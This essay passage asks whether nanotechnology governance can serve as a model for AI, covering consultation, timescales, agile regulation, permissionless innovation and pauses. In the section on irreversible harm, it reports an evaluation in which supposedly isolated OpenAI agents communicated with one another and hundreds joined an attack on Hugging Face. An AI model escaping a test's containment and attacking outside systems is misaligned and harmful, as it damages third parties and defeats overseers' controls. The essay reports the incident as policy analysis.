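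### What became of the 2006 challenges

The five challenges that Maynard and thirteen colleagues set in *Nature* are a more concrete test. The last deadline passed in November 2021, and by then the results were patchy.

Governments missed the first deadline, which gave them twelve months to produce a research strategy. The US national initiative did not publish one until 2008. Maynard sat on the National Academies panel that reviewed it, and then on a second Academies committee that worked on a research strategy from 2010 to 2013.

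Instruments improved, though not as much as the group had hoped. By 2021 workplaces could buy portable monitors that counted nanoparticles or estimated their surface area, but these cost thousands of dollars and generally couldn't tell an engineered particle from engine exhaust. In 2013 NIOSH, Maynard's former employer, recommended an exposure limit for carbon nanotubes based on mass, one microgram per cubic meter of air, despite hygienists' early doubts about that measure.

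Toxicologists made the most progress on fibers. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the rest. The OECD revised its standard inhalation tests to suit nanomaterials in 2018, seven years after the deadline for validated screening methods. Those tests use animals, and regulators still relied heavily on animal testing in 2021, when alternatives were due. Researchers had models for predicting how some materials behave, but regulators still mostly judged nanomaterials case by case.

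The group had also wanted systems in place by 2011 for assessing a material from manufacture to disposal. In December 2011, the EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked the information and processes to manage the risks of nanomaterials effectively. Five years later, Bosso reported that the law still made it hard for the agency to collect the data such assessments need.

Nanotechnology spread without much of the safety science that Maynard's group had called for. The materials in wide use may be mostly harmless, or the research that was done may have steered companies away from the worst ones. It is also too early to rule out diseases that develop slowly. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after someone inhales asbestos, and companies have not made nanotubes at large scale for that long.

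### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The lack of a backlash against nanotechnology has several possible explanations. Consultation may have earned trust, few people may have noticed the technology, it may have become part of ordinary products, or there may have been no scandal. That outcome doesn't help to choose between them.

Comparing countries would help, because some held many public dialogues on nanotechnology and others held few or none. If opposition was equally weak in both groups, consultation was probably not the main reason.

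Other technologies offer a rougher comparison. Matthew Jaffe, a reader of Guston's post, pointed out that the internet and cell phones had spread without significant public engagement. Guston replied that a citizens' conference on telecommunications had taken place in Massachusetts in 1997, but one conference hardly counts as broad consultation. Jaffe's examples suggest that a technology can become universal without broad public consultation. They don't show that skipping it did no harm, and someone worried about privacy might cite the internet as a reason to consult the public early.

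In 2013 the European Union began requiring cosmetics companies to mark nano-ingredients on their labels, and Sutcliffe reported no apparent effect on sales. This is weak evidence against the view that shoppers stayed calm only because they didn't know which products contained nanomaterials. The mark is a single word in brackets in the ingredients list, and many shoppers may never have read it.

The most direct evidence would be a decision that changed because of what outsiders said, such as a product a company dropped or a rule an agency rewrote. There are few strong examples of the general public having this effect. In a comment on Guston's post, Sutcliffe suggested that Britain's attention to health and safety might reflect what people said in public dialogues, but she saw little else change in response.

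There is better evidence that consulting experts from other fields helped. Toxicologists tested long nanotubes early because of what they knew about asbestos. Maynard and Dudley want AI developers to listen to both outside experts and the public, and this example supports listening to the experts. It doesn't show that a citizens' panel would have found the problem.

### Who takes part in AI policy now

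By 2023 AI already had the three things that Maynard and Dudley say consultation produced for nanotechnology. According to the briefing Maynard edited, technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, the OECD adopted AI principles in 2019, and the engineering association IEEE was writing standards on matters such as transparency. UNESCO also ran a worldwide consultation before 193 countries adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

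Maynard and Dudley still called AI development exclusionary. Presumably they thought such bodies included too few outsiders or did not change what companies and governments did. That standard is reasonable, but nanotechnology's public engagement also does badly by it, as Guston's post shows.

Their complaint about the White House and the Senate also covered only part of American AI policy. In October 2022 the White House had published a nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered discrimination, privacy and access to a human alternative to automated systems. The Arizona State briefing noted in April 2025 that American policy had been in flux since the change of administration that January.

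Later evidence from other countries suggests that the problem persists in a somewhat different form. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force said that only four of its thirty members focused on safety and that the rest were there to talk about growth. Inglesant (2025), in *Responsible AI*, similarly complained that Britain's AI plan pushed aside societal concerns.

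Both writers are critics of these policies, and neither counted how many members of the public had given officials their views. The Canadian figure also measures something different from what the 2023 claim describes. A person who works on AI safety may well be a computer scientist, and a person who talks about growth may have no technical training. As of late 2026, it is fair to say that business interests still carry great weight in official AI policy, but harder to say that technical experts crowd out everyone else. People can also influence policy without being consulted, by voting, suing or campaigning.

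Some advocates of public involvement now prefer an older model. In June 2026 the MIT Museum held a symposium on the 1976 debate over recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council had paused the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to review them, and the panel let the work proceed with extra safeguards. MIT's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026) reports that the museum's director afterward called the episode a "forgotten blueprint" for governing AI. Unlike most of the nanotechnology forums, the Cambridge panel directly informed a government decision.

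Maynard's support for broad consultation has not weakened. In *Designing the technological futures we aspire to*, Maynard (2025) wrote that "all of us" should probably be asking questions about the risks and benefits of transformative technologies. Arizona State University's 2026 profile of him, *Andrew Maynard*, describes a belief that everyone has a right to understand and shape the future. This differs from the argument he and Dudley made in 2023, that outsiders' knowledge is essential to a technology's success, because a right to take part would hold even if nanotechnology would have succeeded without consulting anyone.

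Consultation on AI would also have to include the right to say no. Maryse de la Giroday, another reader of Guston's post, asked what would happen if engagement ended in "a thoughtful rejection", and Sutcliffe replied that Britain's response to genetically modified crops was arguably an example. If people can only steer transformative AI, as Maynard maintains, it is unclear what a government should do when the people it consults do not want the technology at all.

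## Does AI move too fast for the nanotechnology approach?

Citizens' panels, toxicology studies and technical standards can take years, and nanotechnology spread slowly enough for governments to attempt all three. Maynard doubts that they will have as much time with AI. In the December 2023 seminar where he offered nanotechnology as a model, he also argued that societies might not be able to cope with AI in the way they have coped with earlier technologies.

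### When consequences outrun solutions

Maynard described innovation as a loop in which people innovate to solve a problem, the solution has consequences, and some of these become the next problem. In his slides, he attributed the vast majority of today's social, environmental and economic challenges to past innovation. In his account, societies have coped because they had time to respond.

He compares the time a technology's consequences take to appear (T-consequences) with the time people need to develop solutions to them (T-innovation). Trial and error works while T-consequences is much larger than T-innovation. For instance, a city whose smog thickens over decades can try cleaner fuels after the first bad winters. Once T-consequences is smaller, new harms arrive before anyone has dealt with the old ones.

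| | Consequences much slower than solutions | Consequences faster than solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Negative: harm prompts a correction that reduces it | Positive: each effect amplifies the next |
| Cause and effect | Intuitive and linear | Complex and nonlinear |
| Simple models of innovation | Apply | Don't apply |
| What people need | Trial and error | Unconventional thinking |

Maynard seems to have worded the danger backwards on one slide, putting consequences on the longer timescale. In the question he asked aloud, as ASU News reported it, he put them on the shorter one.

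In his 2025 interview with The Innovator, Maynard illustrated the problem with a thought experiment from Al Bartlett. A beaker contains one bacterium at 11 p.m., the population doubles every minute, and the beaker is full at midnight. At 11:55 it is only about 3 percent full, and an observer could conclude that there was plenty of room. Maynard's point is that people plan badly for growth like this. But the beaker has a fixed growth rate and a known limit, and nobody knows either for the harms of AI.

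Some harms leave no time to respond. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and learned of their mistake only when it exploded with a force of 15 megatons. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

Maynard's scheme does not account for consequences that are slow but still dangerous. With asbestos, T-consequences was decades long, yet trial and error failed badly. People kept inhaling the fibers while nothing seemed wrong, and removing the asbestos later could not undo the exposure. Besides time, trial and error requires that someone can see the harm building up and that stopping the cause stops the damage. People might not notice a gradual loss of human skills to AI, even over thirty years.

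### What else Maynard thinks is new

Another slide from the seminar lists reasons to think that society is near a tipping point. Some concern the world: eight billion people, limited resources, "extreme planetary coupling", massive networking, and the ability to manipulate biological, material and computer systems. Others concern the technology. Machines can mimic what makes people human and use information in ways that people can't. Technologies are becoming integrated with human bodies, and researchers may reach "inaccessible islands" of discovery, which presumably means findings that people could not get to in small steps from what they already know. The slide also lists artificial reasoning, awareness, consciousness and general intelligence, with question marks.

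Several of these are not specific to AI. Nanotechnologists also manipulate materials, and the concern about networks is older than the current debate. In *Responsible development of new technologies critical in complex, connected world*, Maynard (2015) used the Indian blackout of July 31, 2012, as a warning. An overloaded power line tripped at 1 p.m., other lines failed as they took up the load, and by 1:03 the grid was in chaos. More than 600 million people lost power. But AI does make more use of networks than nanomaterials do. A manufacturer has to make and ship every batch of nanotubes, while an AI company can change a model in an afternoon for millions of users.

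AI's ability to mimic humans is its clearest difference from nanotechnology, because nanoparticles can't persuade people. Maynard has pursued this since the seminar. Among the essays listed on the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Artificial intelligence* page, one is about what happens when AI systems start to influence "who we are and how we behave". Another examines the risk that advanced AI will manipulate people in terms of motive, means and opportunity. This could be a particular problem for the nanotechnology approach, because consultation assumes that people form their own views of a technology, and some of the people consulted about AI will have discussed it with an AI system first.

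Bryce, Leach and colleagues (2022), scholars of responsible innovation, identify a further difference in what they call "metatechnologies", core information technologies that greatly expand what people can do and on which other technologies are built. They argue that responsible innovation has a chance of steering digital innovation only if it takes account of how digital innovation is changing. Early consultation about a metatechnology has to cover products that nobody has thought of yet.

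### Putting dates on the argument

Maynard's slides don't say how long either timescale is. The dates below give a rough idea, but the comparison is not his.

The 2006 research plan for nanotechnology ran for 15 years. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. At that pace, if a company released a model with a dangerous new ability on the day the act became law, anyone could download a comparable model about 15 months before most of the act took effect.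 Regulators could not recall that model once thousands of people had copied it.

The example leaves out a lot. The three-month gap is in benchmark scores, and some time may pass between a model gaining an ability and anyone doing harm with it. The gap also varies by subject, and in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The 2006 plan included some one-year and three-year targets. Companies were already selling nanomaterials when it began, so safety research lagged behind products then too. Governments can also act under laws they already have. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted that October.

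Competition is also an obstacle. In April 2025 five authors, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves rapidly while companies and countries race each other. Maynard told The Innovator that it made him worry about the "futility" of responsible innovation that takes years when a one-month lag might decide who dominates the world. He hoped the scenario was unlikely.

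The same month, the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, which Maynard directs, released a briefing on the scenario, *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025). An OpenAI model drafted it and Maynard reviewed and edited it, so its wording is not evidence of his own views. The briefing attributes the weakness of responsible innovation to secrecy and geopolitical rivalry as well as speed. Secrecy sets AI apart from nanotechnology, since toxicologists could obtain nanotubes and inject them into mice, but an outside scholar can't test a model that a company keeps to itself.

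The briefing cites two signs that the trouble had already begun. Technology firms had cut their ethics teams, and a 2023 letter in which more than 1,000 experts called for a pause in large-scale training was widely ignored. These are better evidence of commercial pressure than of speed. A company racing a competitor might cut its ethics team even if the technology took twenty years to mature. The briefing concludes that responsible innovation is "insufficient alone" but not obsolete.

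### Agile regulation

To address the timescale problem, Maynard proposes shortening T-innovation for governments through agile regulation, which means rules designed to be tested and revised as a technology changes. He takes his version from a 2020 World Economic Forum toolkit for regulators. The slides name the toolkit's seven tools but don't explain them. The table gives their usual meanings and applies each to an invented AI system that advises patients about their medicines.

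| Tool | What regulators do | With the medicines adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory regulation | Look ahead and prepare before a product arrives | Study what happens if patients stop asking pharmacists |
| Outcomes-focused regulation | Set the result and leave the method to the company | Cap the rate of dangerous advice, whatever the model's design |
| Experimental regulation | Allow small, supervised trials | Try the system on a few hundred patients |
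| Data-driven regulation | Collect evidence continually and adjust | Require weekly reports of errors |
| Self- and co-regulation | Let industry write some of the rules, alone or with government | Have developers and pharmacists agree on a safety test |
| Joined-up regulation | Coordinate agencies | Issue one set of instructions from the medicines and privacy regulators |
| International regulatory collaboration | Work with other countries | Accept another country's test results |

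His main example is the regulatory sandbox, an experimental tool in the European Union's AI Act. A sandbox lets a company develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The European Parliament wanted sandboxes partly so that small firms could develop AI without pressure from the industry's largest companies.

The company behind the medicines adviser would first agree a test plan with its national authority. It might then let 200 patients use the system while a pharmacist checks every answer. If the pharmacist finds that the system misses a dangerous combination of drugs common among older patients, the company corrects it and tests it again. The authority then writes a report the company can use to show that it complies with the law. Under the act, the authority can suspend the test if a significant risk cannot be adequately reduced. The company must still compensate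 anyone it harms, but it avoids fines if it follows the plan in good faith. The regulator can also use what it learns in the next version of its guidance.

Regulation that includes sandboxes can still be slow to arrive. The AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. Legislators did add rules for general-purpose models partway through, after chatbots made the first draft look dated. Rules that are easy to change are also easy to drop, as happened with President Biden's 2023 executive order. It required the developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government, but his successor revoked it in early 2025.

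### Can it act before an irreversible harm?

The medicines sandbox works because mistakes are small and a pharmacist catches them. A regulator can't use a sandbox to learn about a harm that must not happen even once. Tests of AI agents may also not stay contained, and could then cause the harm they are meant to reveal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

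Of the seven tools, only anticipatory regulation is meant to be used in advance, and the people using it may look in the wrong place. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* observes that scholars closely scrutinized geoengineering research while companies were already using hydraulic fracturing at scale. With AI, a regulator could spend two years on superintelligence and miss a fraud tool, or the reverse.

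Regulators could act in time if legislators gave them the authority beforehand and specified what would trigger it. The April 2025 briefing suggests licenses for training runs above a certain size and "tripwire" systems that shut a model down automatically if it exceeds set limits. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, has a related program called "radical optionality", which it describes as an effort to preserve flexibility while the future of AI is uncertain. In *Radical Optionality*, LawAI researchers Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate, even compared with past emerging technologies, whose regulatory record they consider mixed. Agile regulation without powers granted in advance is probably good at improving products but poor at preventing catastrophes.

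### The case for permissionless innovation

Some people think the default should be the opposite of Maynard's. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute in Washington, advocates permissionless innovation, the view that new technologies should be allowed by default and problems dealt with as they appear. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he describes a choice between a legal default closer to a green light and one closer to the red light of the precautionary principle. Under his default, courts and agencies would still enforce existing laws, legislators could pass laws against specific abuses, and government could help industry write voluntary standards.

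Supporters can point to the internet, since American information technology flourished under this presumption for almost 25 years, according to the Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*. They also think people underestimate the harm early controls do, because a patient harmed by an AI system can complain, while nobody complains about a cure that a rule kept someone from developing. In *Regulating AI*, an interview published by the American Enterprise Institute, the policy scholar Bronwyn Howell argues that uncertain developments can turn out well or badly, and that strict early constraints stop both kinds.

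The timescale argument can even support this position. If legislators need years to write a rule and the technology changes in months, the rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect, and companies will still pay to comply with it. Nanotechnology is also an awkward precedent for Maynard here, because American regulators relied on old laws and voluntary reporting, which is fairly close to what Thierer recommends, and no disaster followed.

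Thierer allows an exception in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, where he accepts stronger grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Read literally, the exception covers only harms that meet all five conditions. It would exclude a catastrophe with a 5 percent chance of happening, which is not highly probable, and one that may be ten years away, which is not immediate. Waiting for proof is most dangerous in such cases.

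Maynard replied in an essay summarized on the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's page *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*. The summary includes the question of what could possibly go wrong "as we prize the guardrails of responsibility off" AI and other advanced technologies. The seminar slides help explain why he objects. Dealing with problems as they appear is trial and error, which he says fails once consequences arrive faster than solutions. He also assumes that AI developed without forethought is more likely to do harm than good.

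The first of these reasons is stronger than the second, for which the slides give no evidence. Supporters of permissionless innovation can point to the internet, while Nielsen counts asbestos, DDT, leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer among the failures of laissez-faire. These examples don't show which default is better on average. But averages matter less when one failure could be permanent, and in those cases Maynard's argument is stronger. Thierer's default is much easier to defend for a hiring tool or a writing assistant, where someone can correct mistakes.

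### Steering or stopping

People who want to pause or ban advanced AI can accept the timescale argument in full and draw a different conclusion. If consequences are arriving faster than solutions, governments can try to speed up the solutions, as agile regulation does, or they can slow the technology down. Maynard rules out stopping it. That was one of the "base assumptions" in his slides, and in a 2025 article for the Yidan Prize Foundation, *The future of being human*, he still held that people can steer innovation but can't stop it. But his warning about "throttled" development assumes that someone can slow it down.

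Critics argue that interested parties present AI's course as inevitable when it is a choice. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published a post titled "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. Scholars quoted in the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* argue that myths of technological determinism protect the interests that now dominate innovation.

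A worldwide ban would need rival governments to cooperate. One argument is that they might do so out of self-interest, since no country would benefit from winning what dw2blog calls "a suicide race". On this view, countries could agree to forgo superintelligence, monitor one another, and still get most of the benefits from more limited AI. The April 2025 briefing also lists treaties that cap computing power, an international inspectorate and emergency moratoria on certain kinds of development. Maynard's 2023 premise seems to exclude these options. He edited the briefing, though a language model drafted the list.

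Events in 2026 partly tested the premise. The Commerce Department's order kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for nearly three weeks, until July 1. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So a government can halt a model's release, and a company can postpone training one. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

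Legislators have proposed going much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a critical article in Reason that November, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Neither is law, and even if Congress passed both, an American ban on development would not bind Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the best open-weight model.

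Events in 2026 have already disproved Maynard's premise if it means that nobody can hold AI back at all. If it means that nobody can prevent transformative AI everywhere and for good, it is an untested forecast about politics, because governments have not tried. A regulator who treats that forecast as settled has little reason to seek the power to halt a training run. Without that power, regulators trying to steer AI may only be able to ask companies to change course.
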